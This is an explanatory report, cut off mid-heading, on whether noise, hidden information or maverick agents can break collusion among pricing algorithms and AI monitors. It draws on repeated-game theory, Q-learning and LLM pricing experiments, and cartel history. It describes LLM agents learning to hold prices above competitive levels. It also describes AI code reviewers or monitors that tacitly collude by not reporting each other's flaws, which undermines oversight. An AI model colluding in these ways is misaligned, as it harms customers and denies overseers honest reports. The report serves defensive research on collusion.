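# Noise and maverick agents as defenses against collusion among AI systems

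## What is collusion among AI systems, and how could noise or a maverick stop it?

Collusion is cooperation, at someone else's expense, between parties who should be competing with or checking one another. The textbook case is two shops that both keep their prices high, so their customers pay more. Companies now use software to set prices on online marketplaces, trade securities and bid for advertising space, and AI developers use some AI systems to monitor others. Economists have long argued that collusion is fragile when the participants cannot see clearly what the others are doing, or when one of them, a maverick, refuses to go along. These ideas suggest defending against collusion among AI agents by adding noise, meaning deliberate randomness, or by adding a maverick.

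### Sellers, monitors and auditors

AI agents collude when they act for their joint benefit against the interest of those they should compete against or report to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says collusion usually means secretive cooperation at the expense of other parties, but extends the term to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a formal definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, in which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. The paper objects that this definition requires intention and leaves out communication. Requiring intention makes the definition awkward to apply to a simple pricing program, which has no intentions in any ordinary sense.

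Tacit collusion, unlike explicit collusion, needs no agreement or message, only participants who react to each other's conduct. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) quotes the OECD's description of competitors keeping prices up by "recognizing their mutual interdependence", and notes that most jurisdictions permit this. Its main real-world example is German petrol retailing, where margins rose by 28 percent in local markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did not change.

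Researchers differ over whether high prices alone amount to collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) hold that they do not and, following the economist Joseph Harrington, look for a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) define collusion more broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design.

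The choice matters for the defenses because noise can't weaken threats where none exist. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a case without threats, which Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues worked out mathematically. One seller uses a strong form of no-regret strategy, a learning rule that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. The other seller ignores its rival and picks prices at random, using fixed probabilities that favor very high prices. The learner's prices drift upward, the two earn nearly equal profits, and neither would gain by changing its algorithm. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, does not regard this as collusion, which he calls "a two-way thing".

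The definition also covers AI systems that supervise others. A monitor checks another system's conduct as it happens, and an auditor examines it afterwards. Either one colludes if it fails to report misconduct because both it and the system it supervises gain from its silence. Suppose that two AI agents review each other's code. Each would earn credit for reporting a flaw that the other had hidden, but each has flaws of its own to hide. If each agent is as lenient or strict as the other was in the last review, the pair can settle into lenient reviews without ever discussing it, much as two shops can settle on a high price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that several promising safety methods rely on AI systems not cooperating in this way, including scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

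### The repeated game and the grim trigger

The short-term profit from cheating threatens tacit collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round while both charge a high price. Call this C, the profit from colluding. A seller that undercuts the other wins most of the customers and earns 15 in that round, which is D, the profit from cheating. If both undercut, each earns 6, which is N, the profit from competing. A seller that keeps its price high while the other undercuts earns less than 6. So in a single round, each seller earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore charge the competitive price, at which neither can gain by changing its own price alone. Game theorists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

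Repeated competition changes a seller's incentives, because cheating today can be punished tomorrow. The simplest way to punish it is the grim-trigger strategy, which Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Each seller charges the high price in the first round and keeps charging it as long as both did so in the round before. Otherwise, it charges the competitive price. One price cut therefore sends both sellers to the competitive price for good. The threat is believable because neither seller can then gain by changing its price alone.

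Whether the threat is enough depends on patience, the weight that a seller puts on future profit. Economists write it as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 in the next round counts as 9 today. A seller that colludes for ever expects

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A seller that cheats now collects D once and N in every later round, which comes to

D + δN / (1 − δ).

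Colluding is at least as good when C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With D = 15, C = 10 and N = 6, the threshold is 5/9, or about 0.56. The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each round of punishment. At δ = 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and cheating 21, so the seller cheats. At δ = 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and cheating 24, so the seller colludes. If cheating becomes more profitable or punishment milder, a seller must be more patient to keep colluding.

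The derivation assumes that a seller detects all cheating and never mistakes honest behavior for cheating. Noise can work as a defense because it makes the seller's observations unreliable, which changes the calculation. The derivation also assumes that the agents are tempted to cheat. For the two code reviewers, D is what a reviewer gets by reporting its partner. If both have the same goals, as copies of one model might, reporting may bring no gain. Then D is no larger than C, the threshold drops to zero or below, and the pair colludes without patience or threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also allows for this case, under the heading of jointly misaligned agents. A defense that works on sellers by weakening their threats would not stop such a pair.

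The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, both competitive and collusive. Even for sellers, the theorem is not enough to predict which outcome a given pair of algorithms will reach, so researchers have turned to simulation.

### The standard simulated market

Much of the experimental work uses one market, in the form that Calvano and colleagues gave it. Two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same time, round after round. Customers buy from one seller, from the other, or not at all, according to a formula that economists call logit demand:

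share of seller 1 = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a = 2 is the quality of each product, and μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products are. The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1 to supply.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two benchmark prices. If s is each seller's share when both charge the same price, the competitive price solves p = 1 + μ/(1 − s), which gives about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, solves p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2s), which gives about 1.92. The equations differ because a monopolist owning both products accounts for the sales one product takes from the other, while a competing seller ignores its rival's lost sales. About 6 percent of customers buy nothing at the competitive price, and about 27 percent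 buy nothing at the monopoly price.

With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 22.29 per round at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. If one seller charges the monopoly price, the other can earn the most that round, roughly 41, by undercutting it at about 1.66. With these numbers, the grim-trigger formula gives a threshold of about 0.39, in line with the roughly 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues report, so collusion in this market does not take unusual patience.

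The collusion index places a price between the two benchmarks:

collusion index = (price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and can fall outside that range. Calvano and colleagues use a similar measure based on profits, called the profit gain. The two measures can give different values because profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly price. If both sellers charged 1.79, the price index would be 0.70 and the profit gain about 0.89.

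### Q-learning agents

The experiment that made this market standard used Q-learning agents, simple programs that estimate the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The agents of Calvano and colleagues could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. Each kept a table with one entry for every price it might charge after every pair of past prices, 3,375 entries in all. After each round it revised one entry:

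new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round),

where α sets the speed of learning and δ was 0.95. At first the agents picked prices at random. As the rounds passed they picked the price with the highest value more and more often.

The agents learned to collude. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the profit gain lay between 70 and 90 percent, and it was 85 percent in the case studied most closely. In a test of what held prices up, one agent was forced to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. This temporary punishment made cheating unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Grim trigger never appeared, because agents that experiment at random keep "cheating" by accident, and an endless punishment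 would have trapped them. Agents with no memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level.

Some variations weakened the result without removing it. A third seller lowered the profit gain to 64 percent and a fourth to 56. Random swings in demand lowered it to 80 or 70 percent, depending on their size, and a rival that entered and left at random brought it below 60.

One obvious weakness of the study as a forecast of real markets is that its agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, about 850,000 in one ordinary configuration. Bichler and colleagues also list studies that dispute how readily Q-learning colludes, including one in which enough random exploration made the collusion disappear. They see little evidence that sellers use Q-learning much.

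### Language models in the same market

An agent run by a large language model (LLM) needs no such training. Fish and colleagues (last revised August 2026) put pairs of LLM agents in the same market for 300 rounds at a time. They used GPT-4 in the main experiment because, of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes on plans and insights that it had written to itself in the previous round. The researchers did not tell the agents the demand formula or that their competitor was a computer, and the agents could not exchange messages.

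Every agent was instructed to maximize long-run profit. The experiment compared two endings for those instructions, with 21 runs each. The profit prompt (P1 in the paper) told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt (P2) encouraged risky experiments and said that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. Both led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69, a collusion index of about 0.48. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and joint profits near the maximum.

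The agents' conduct modestly supports the idea that threats held these prices up. When a competitor lowered its price by 1, an agent with the profit prompt lowered its own by about 0.10 in the next round, and an agent with the undercutting prompt by about 0.02. Both responses were far weaker than those of the Q-learning agents.

Fish and colleagues also used the notes for a more direct test. They rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a planted sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops for fear of a price war. They did this 3,024 times and compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally set. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup over cost. The increase was 0.058 under the undercutting prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt, whose agents may already have been inclined to avoid price wars. Planted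 sentences in favor of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so the content evidently mattered, not just the erasure of the notes. Still, the average increase is less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price, and only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war. Worry about retaliation explains part of the high prices, but the rest is still unexplained.

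Several further checks bear on the defenses:

- Random demand left prices above the competitive level. The swings were small, however, and the agents still saw each other's prices exactly, so cheating was as visible as before. The check says little about noise as a defense.
- When an agent with the profit prompt met one with the undercutting prompt, both still priced above the competitive level. The profit-prompt agent charged less than it did against its own kind, and its rival earned more than it did.
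- An instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make collusion harder, changed almost nothing. The average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without it.
- GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, averaged 1.79 with the profit prompt, an index of about 0.70. The median run was lower, at 1.72. Average profit was 27.19, well short of the 32.5 or so that two sellers would each earn if both charged 1.79 throughout, so the prices must have been uneven.

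Follow-up work by the same group found the tendency, in varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found prices above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt but only 29 percent with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was slightly below competitive. A defense may therefore seem to work on one model only because that model was barely colluding in the first place.

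### Four ways to intervene

Noise and mavericks cover four different interventions, which act on different parts of the collusive arrangement.

Blurring what agents see does not change their incentives, but it means they cannot always tell when one of them cheats. A marketplace might publish competitors' prices late, rounded or with random errors. Colluders then risk false alarms, which signal cheating when there was none, and may also miss real cheating.

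Randomization can also apply to what agents do, rather than what they observe. An operator can make agents take some actions at random. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists forced randomization among the measures that an overseer agent with no stake in the reward could trigger when it detects suspicious coordination. An operator can also randomize which agents meet, so that the victim of cheating may never face the cheater again. Calvano and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave trained Q-learning agents new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. This suggests that a single reshuffle interrupts collusion only briefly.

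Mixing different agents relies on heterogeneity, meaning differences in goals, data, algorithm or underlying model. The effect is easiest to see with patience. The threshold of 0.56 in the example applies to each seller separately, so a seller with a discount factor of 0.5 will cheat however patient its partner is. A partner that expects this has no reason to keep its own price high. Other differences may not work the same way.

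Planting a maverick means adding a participant that, by incentive, temperament or design, does not go along with the others' collusion. This is different from mixing models or data, since a maverick can share both with the others and a mixed group may contain no maverick. The maverick's effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary competition, because a newcomer also adds a seller to the market. In the Q-learning experiments, adding an ordinary third seller, just as ready to collude as the first two, cut the profit gain from 85 percent to 64 percent. Garra tested an entrant that set its prices at random, and any fall in prices in such a test has to be compared with the fall that one more ordinary competitor would have caused.

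## Why should noise break collusion, and when does it fail to?

Since the 1960s, economists have studied collusion among sellers who cannot see every price their rivals charge. Some of the noise they examined makes collusion impossible, no matter how patient the sellers are. Much of it only lowers the profit from colluding, and some cartels have even deliberately withheld information from their members.

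### Secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler treated policing a price agreement as an information problem. A seller that secretly gives discounts earns more than one that keeps to the agreed price. Its rivals rarely see the discounts, but they see customers leave. Since customers also leave for other reasons, a rival has to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when 15 losses would be normal, may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000, when 300 would be normal, has good reason to suspect the die.

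Stigler calculated that if rivals have a 1 percent chance of learning of each discount, the chance that they learn of at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 100 discounts and almost 100 percent for 1,000. He therefore predicted that sellers would keep to a collusive price when they deal with many small buyers and undercut it when they deal with a few large ones. He also predicted that collusion would work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then learns exactly what the others bid.

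Secret price cuts are harder to detect when rivals see only their own losses. Stigler calculated the effect for ten sellers and 100 customers, each of whom returns to the usual seller 90 percent of the time. A secret price-cutter could raise its sales by about 50 percent before its gains from any one rival looked suspicious. If the nine rivals pooled their data, the limit fell to about 29 percent. Sellers can therefore undo some of the noise by sharing data or by waiting for more of the noise to average out.

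A cartel must be able to both detect and punish cheating. *Evaluating Mergers for Coordinated Effects and the Role of "Parallel Accommodating Conduct"* (Harrington, 2013) restates Stigler's argument that sellers must expect cheating to lower their later profits. A seller that locks its customers into long contracts before its rivals react has little to fear, even if everyone sees it cheat. Noise makes cheating harder to detect but does not change the punishment.

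### Price wars without a cheater

Stigler left open what colluding sellers should do with ambiguous evidence. Green and Porter (1984) gave an answer in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and random swings in demand. The firms see the price but not the swings or each other's output. They restrict output to keep the price high and agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below the trigger, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume colluding.

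In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats, so the firms know that every price war is a false alarm. They fight anyway, because if they let a low price pass, cheating would become safe and collusion would collapse. Recurring price wars therefore sustain collusion in this model, though economists had often taken them as a sign that collusion was failing.

For example, a cartel with a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm each week and ten-week price wars would have about one war a year and spend a fifth of its time competing. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railroad cartel in the 1880s. Such a cartel lost money because of unseen swings in demand, but it could survive them.

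### A signal that is sometimes wrong

We can use a simpler model to calculate how much noise a cartel can withstand. Suppose that after each round both sellers see one public signal, either good or bad, and learn nothing else about each other's price. The signal is bad with probability q if both colluded (the false alarm rate), and with a higher probability r if one cheated. The profits C, D and N mean the same as before but are now averages, because a seller that could work out its rival's price from its own profit would not need the signal.

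Under grim trigger, the first bad signal ends collusion for good. Let G be the present value of colluding over and above competing. Collusion brings an extra C − N this round and survives into the next with probability 1 − q, so

G = (C − N) + δ(1 − q)G, which gives G = (C − N) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

A seller that cheats gains D − C at once and raises the chance of losing G from q to r. It has no reason to cheat if

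D − C ≤ δ(r − q)G.

Putting in the value of G gives the condition for collusion:

(D − C)(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≤ δ(r − q)(C − N).

With a perfect signal, q = 0 and r = 1, and the condition reduces to the earlier threshold of 5/9. Keppo and colleagues analyze the case in which sellers sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, so q = 0 and the required patience is (D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N)). With D = 15, C = 10 and N = 6, the required patience rises to 0.71 if the signal catches half of all cheating and to 0.93 if it catches a tenth. It never reaches 1, so a sufficiently patient pair can collude even if the signal catches cheating very rarely.

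False alarms are more damaging. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes q(D − C) ≤ (r − q)(C − N), or

r/q ≥ 1 + (D − C)/(C − N).

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.25. If a bad signal is less than 2.25 times as likely after cheating as after honest conduct, even perfectly patient sellers cannot collude by this method.

Grim trigger is a wasteful way to collude under noise, because a false alarm sooner or later ends the arrangement. Sellers would do better with the mildest punishment that still deters cheating. A cheater gains D − C and raises the chance of punishment by r − q, so the punishment must cost it at least (D − C)/(r − q). Honest sellers suffer the same punishment with probability q in every round. The best average profit that patient sellers can reach, if the punishment hits both alike, is therefore

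C − q(D − C)/(r − q) = C − (D − C)/(r/q − 1).

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce (1991) derived a formula of this kind in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.6, the punishment must cost 10. Sellers bear that cost in one round out of ten, so they average 9. In practice, a four-round price war is long enough and leaves them about 8.9. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the punishment must cost 16.7, and the average drops to 5, less than the 6 they would earn by competing. A harsher price war would not help, because the formula depends only on how much punishment sellers expect, not on how they spread it out.

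| Signal | r/q | Patience needed under grim trigger | Best average profit for very patient sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0, r = 1 | no false alarms | 0.56 | 10 |
| q = 0, r = 0.5 | no false alarms | 0.71 | 10 |
| q = 0.1, r = 0.6 | 6 | 0.77 | 9 |
| q = 0.2, r = 0.6 | 3 | 0.89 | 7.5 |
| q = 0.3, r = 0.6 | 2 | cannot collude | 6, by competing |

The noise has to be heavy to break collusion. Suppose a marketplace replaces a perfectly accurate signal with a coin flip in a share x of rounds. Then q = x/2 and r = 1 − x/2, and the ratio r/q falls below 2.25 only when x exceeds 8/13, or about 62 percent of rounds.

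The shape of the noise matters too. If the marketplace instead publishes a price with a bell-shaped random error, and cheating lowers the published figure by one standard deviation, the sellers can choose how low a figure counts as a bad signal. If they react to anything more than one standard deviation below normal, q is 0.16 and r is 0.50, and patient sellers average 7.7. At two standard deviations they average 9.2, and at three 9.7, because an extremely low figure, though rare, is much more likely after cheating than without it. Waiting for such strong evidence requires severe punishment, and under grim trigger the patience required rises from 0.90 at one standard deviation to 0.98 at three. Bell-shaped errors thus stop impatient sellers from colluding but not very patient ones. Coin-flip noise has no extreme values, so sellers cannot wait for stronger evidence in this way.

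### Late news and quick reactions

Publishing information late can make collusion worthwhile again, even though it seems like a milder form of hiding it. The signal with q = 0.3 and r = 0.6 made collusion pointless, but this changes if the marketplace publishes signals two at a time, after every second round, and the sellers start a price war only if both are bad. Both are bad with probability 0.09 if the sellers collude throughout and 0.18 if one of them cheats once. Cheating once gains 5 and raises the probability of a price war by 0.09, so the price war must cost a seller 5/0.09, or about 56, to deter it. Sellers who never cheat bear this cost in 9 percent of the two-round periods, or 2.5 per round on average. Their average profit is 7.5, comfortably above 6. Cheating in both rounds is also unprofitable, since it gains 10 but raises the expected punishment by 15.

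The scheme depends on the delay, because a seller that saw a good signal after the first round would know that no price war could follow and would cheat in the second. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce proved more generally that when partners are patient, faster reporting of noisy information makes cooperation harder.

Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, showed that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude at all under three conditions. Noisy information must arrive continuously rather than in sudden events, the firms must be able to change their output quickly, and the market price must depend only on total output, so the firms cannot tell from it which of them overproduced. The noise is the constant random movement of that price.

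Noise can break collusion when firms make decisions often, because the gain from colluding between one decision and the next shrinks faster than the rate of false alarms. If firms decide 100 times as often, this gain falls to a hundredth. But the average price over such a short time is very noisy, so the rate of false alarms needed to deter cheating falls only to about a tenth. Eventually the price wars triggered by false alarms cancel out the entire gain. In a numerical example with 100 decisions a year, collusion raises profits by at most 1.5 percent over competing, compared with 12.5 percent for a perfect cartel.

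The makers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, had a version of this problem. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount, the cartel first tried to monitor a target price. Prices fell, and European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was indeed overproducing but could answer that there were many others to blame. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month. A company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. Monthly reporting slowed the flow of information and let the cartel identify the cheater.

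Sudden events can also restore some collusion if cheating makes visible bad news more likely, because firms can wait for that news and punish when it arrives. If colluding makes good news more likely instead, firms would have to punish the absence of news, but in any short period there is usually no news even when no one cheats.

*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose output in a repeated market with noisy price information. The experiment varied how long participants had to wait before changing their output. Quick reactions normally help collusion, because a cheater has less time to profit before the others respond, but with noisy prices this advantage disappeared. Pricing software can react faster than any of these participants, but the impossibility result also requires noise, and in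 the standard simulated market each agent sees exactly what its rival charged.

### Signals that identify the cheater

In the calculations so far, a bad signal hurts both sellers, because neither knows whom to blame. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the folk theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal. Their central condition is that no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of each signal as a deviation by another, so the players' deviations can be told apart. Under this and some technical conditions, sufficiently patient players can again sustain almost any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

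To see why, suppose each seller in the example has its own signal, which is bad with probability 0.3 if that seller colluded and 0.6 if it cheated. These signals are as noisy as the one that ruled out collusion before. A seller with a bad signal now transfers future profit worth 16.7 to the other, perhaps by letting it have more customers for a while, instead of starting a price war. A seller gains 5 by cheating, but its expected payment rises by 0.3 × 16.7, which is also 5, so cheating brings no advantage. If both collude, each pays in 30 percent of rounds and receives a payment in 30 percent, so the payments cancel out and both average the full 10.

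Noise about who cheated can therefore matter more than noise about whether anyone did. A marketplace that publishes only a total for all sellers removes the information needed for such payments, while one that publishes each seller's price with a random error preserves most of it. The lysine cartel's compensation scheme also depended on identifying who had cheated, and it used sales reports, which are less noisy than a market price.

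### When a cartel prefers not to know

More information can also make cheating more profitable. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky (2018) asked why several cartels had hidden their members' actions and results from one another. They found that this secrecy can sometimes help a cartel sustain higher profits, because well-informed members can find better ways to break the agreement.

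Suppose two sellers have divided a country between them. A seller that knows how business is going in its rival's half can wait for a boom there before invading. If this knowledge raises the profit from cheating from 15 to 20, the patience needed to sustain collusion under grim trigger rises from 0.56 to 0.71. Hiding sales figures from the rival lowers that threshold again. Noise about both what members do and how well they are doing therefore helps the cartel here.

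In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, transparency is associated with collusion mainly when business conditions are volatile, according to MIT News (2018). Wolitzky said there was still no thorough account of when information helps a cartel and when it hurts one.

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a well-documented Japanese bid-rigging cartel that chose the winner of each contract in advance. When the cartel feared defection, it kept the winner's bid secret from the designated losers. A loser who knew the bid could have taken the contract by bidding just below it, while one who didn't know it had to bid much lower or risk losing anyway. A cartel can gain more if the winner also picks its bid at random. Using the cartel's own bids as data, the paper's model suggests that randomizing may raise profits by about 56 percent. An operator that forces AI agents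 to randomize could accidentally protect collusion in the same way, if the agents cannot see each other's choices before they act.

Adding noise to customer data could make collusion easier or harder, depending on how precise the data were to begin with. Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar (2022), in *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, consider firms that receive private, noisy signals of each customer's preferences and can charge different customers different prices. As the signals become more precise, collusion first becomes easier to sustain and then, beyond a threshold, harder. This pattern could arise because better knowledge of customers changes both D and N in the grim-trigger formula. A cheater can aim its discounts at the rival's customers, which raises D, but firms in a price war can do the same to each other, which lowers N.

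### Forgiving strategies

Noise can also occur in actions. The usual model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The two sellers are already playing this game, and we only need to set a profit, say 2, for a seller that keeps its price high while the other undercuts it.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other's last move, does badly here. Suppose each seller makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time. One accidental price cut provokes a cut in return, and the sellers then take turns undercutting each other until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run, each charges the high price only half the time, and the average profit is (10 + 15 + 2 + 6)/4 = 8.25. Rarer accidents do not improve this average, because each run of undercutting then lasts longer.

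Generous tit-for-tat lets some price cuts pass. If each seller overlooks one cut in three, a quarrel soon ends. The share of rounds with a high price, h, satisfies

h = 0.99h + 0.337(1 − h),

where 0.337 is the chance of a high price after the other's cut, accidents included. This gives h = 0.97 and an average profit of about 9.9. Noise that destroys almost half of the cooperation between unforgiving sellers thus costs forgiving ones very little.

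A seller that cheats gains 5 in one round and, if the other retaliates, gets 2 instead of 10 in the next. Unless the other retaliates after at least five in eight price cuts, cheating is profitable even for a very patient seller. Forgiveness protects against accidental cuts but not against a seller that undercuts in every round. Against a generous partner, such a seller earns about 9, less than it would by cooperating, but it leaves the partner with less than the competitive profit. A very patient seller also gains nothing by retaliating against a partner this generous, so both may drift toward forgiving everything, which would make cheating safe.

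The short punishments of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents were forgiving too, although nobody had programmed them to be.

### Random bots that helped people coordinate

Colluding sellers also have to settle on one of many possible high prices before anyone is tempted to cheat. Harrington separates this problem from that of keeping to the chosen price. Noise that makes it harder for sellers to keep to a price could conceivably help them settle on one.

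*Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, 2017) shows how. Shirado and Christakis placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each person could see only their neighbors and had to choose a color different from all of theirs. Everyone in a network shared the goal of removing every color conflict within five minutes. In most of the networks, simple bots held three of the positions. The bots normally picked the color that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbors, but some of them chose at random 10 or 30 percent of the time.

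Slightly random bots in central positions reduced the median time to a solution by 55.6 percent, and they helped most when the problem was hard. People in such networks tend to get stuck because each has chosen the best color given their neighbors' choices, while a conflict remains elsewhere. A random choice briefly creates a new conflict and makes the neighbors reconsider. The bots also changed how people played with one another, so the improvement spread beyond the bots' immediate neighbors.

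The noise in this experiment was in the actions of a few participants, and nobody could profit by cheating the others. The experiment therefore cannot show whether noise would undermine the threats that deter colluders from cheating. It does suggest that a little randomness could help agents stuck at a low price move to one that suits them all.

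## Does noisy data stop pricing algorithms from colluding?

In simulations, noisy data usually makes pricing algorithms collude less, but it rarely stops algorithms that have learned to punish price cuts. Those algorithms need some signal of cheating, but an unreliable one is enough. Other algorithms reach high prices without punishing price cuts, because they test the same prices at the same time and misinterpret the results. Noise can stop this, but only if it makes the algorithms experiment at different times.

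### Price wars among Q-learning agents

The Q-learning agents in the standard simulated market saw exactly what their rivals charged. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, put similar agents in a market modeled on Green and Porter's, where they saw only the last price and not each other's choices. Two sellers decide how much to produce, and the price is the level of demand minus their total output. Demand is either 290 or 310, with equal chance in every round. Competing sellers produce 100 each and earn an average of 10,000 each, while sellers in a perfect cartel produce 75 each and earn an average of 11,250 each.

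The same price can therefore have two explanations. If both sellers produce 75, the price is 160 when demand is high and 140 when it is low. If demand is high but one seller produces 95, the price is also 140.

The agents colluded anyway. Over 1,000 runs, their profit gain averaged 76 percent. Some of the shortfall from full collusion might come from unpredictable demand rather than from the agents' inability to see each other, so Calzolari and colleagues also ran the other combinations:

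| What the agents see | Steady demand | Small swings (290 or 310) | Large swings (250 to 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Small swings in demand reduced collusion by 4.4 points when the agents saw both outputs and by 13.4 points when they saw only the price. The difference, about 9 points, is the effect of confusing cheating with low demand. The same calculation for large swings gives about 18 points, but it is less exact because the agents in those runs could also choose from a wider range of outputs. When demand was steady, agents could work out their rival's output from the price, and those that saw only the price colluded more than those that saw both outputs. This may be because they had a table of 555 entries to learn instead of 3,375.

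In Green and Porter's model, price wars last a fixed number of rounds. The agents remembered only the last price, so they could not count rounds and ended price wars another way. When the price fell, each agent raised its output, but by so little that the next price was slightly higher. They then produced slightly less, and this continued until price and output returned to their earlier levels. Random drops in demand set off these price wars, as did cheating. When demand varied widely, the agents ignored moderate price drops and reacted only to low prices.

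The noise in this market still let sellers detect some cheating with certainty. In the version with small swings, demand never falls below 290, so a price under 140 proves that someone produced more than 75. Rational sellers could collude fully without false alarms by punishing only prices too low for weak demand to explain. By the earlier formula for signals that miss some cheating, this would require a discount factor of about 0.83 even with the large swings, and the agents' was 0.95. The lost profit therefore has more to do with how the agents learn than with any limit set by the noise. Noise that makes false alarms unavoidable would be a harder test.

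Noise that changes slowly seems a weak defense. When Calzolari and colleagues made each round's demand resemble the last (a correlation of 0.9), the profit gain rose to 87 percent. A marketplace that added the same error to a seller's published price for weeks might have a similar problem. Changing partners again helped only briefly. The profit gain fell from 75 to about 40 percent, but was back above 60 percent within a few thousand rounds.

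Hiding information about demand, rather than about rivals' conduct, could either increase or reduce collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) points out that algorithms that can see demand learn more precisely which price suits which conditions, so they can coordinate more easily. But they can also see when a boom makes undercutting most profitable. In the simulations of *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024), where algorithms set prices using signals of what customers would pay, uncertainty increased collusion. More data of this kind, even if irrelevant, made the algorithms compete harder.

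### Hiding the rival's price

The most extreme form of blurring is to remove the rival's price altogether. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) tried this with Q-learning agents in the standard simulated market in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Agents that remembered both sellers' prices stayed above the competitive level. Agents that remembered only their own last one or two prices charged close to that level, but those that remembered their own last three charged more again.

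This is better evidence for hiding information than the price-war experiment, where the market price still reflected what the rival had done. But a real seller also sees its own sales, and a sudden drop in them suggests that a rival has cut its price. Deng and colleagues' agents could not base their next price on their sales. The result may therefore apply less to a marketplace that hides prices than to one where sellers have no clue to each other's conduct. It also comes from only 20 runs per setting, all with pairs of identical agents. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data also matters among LLM agents.

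### High prices by coincidence

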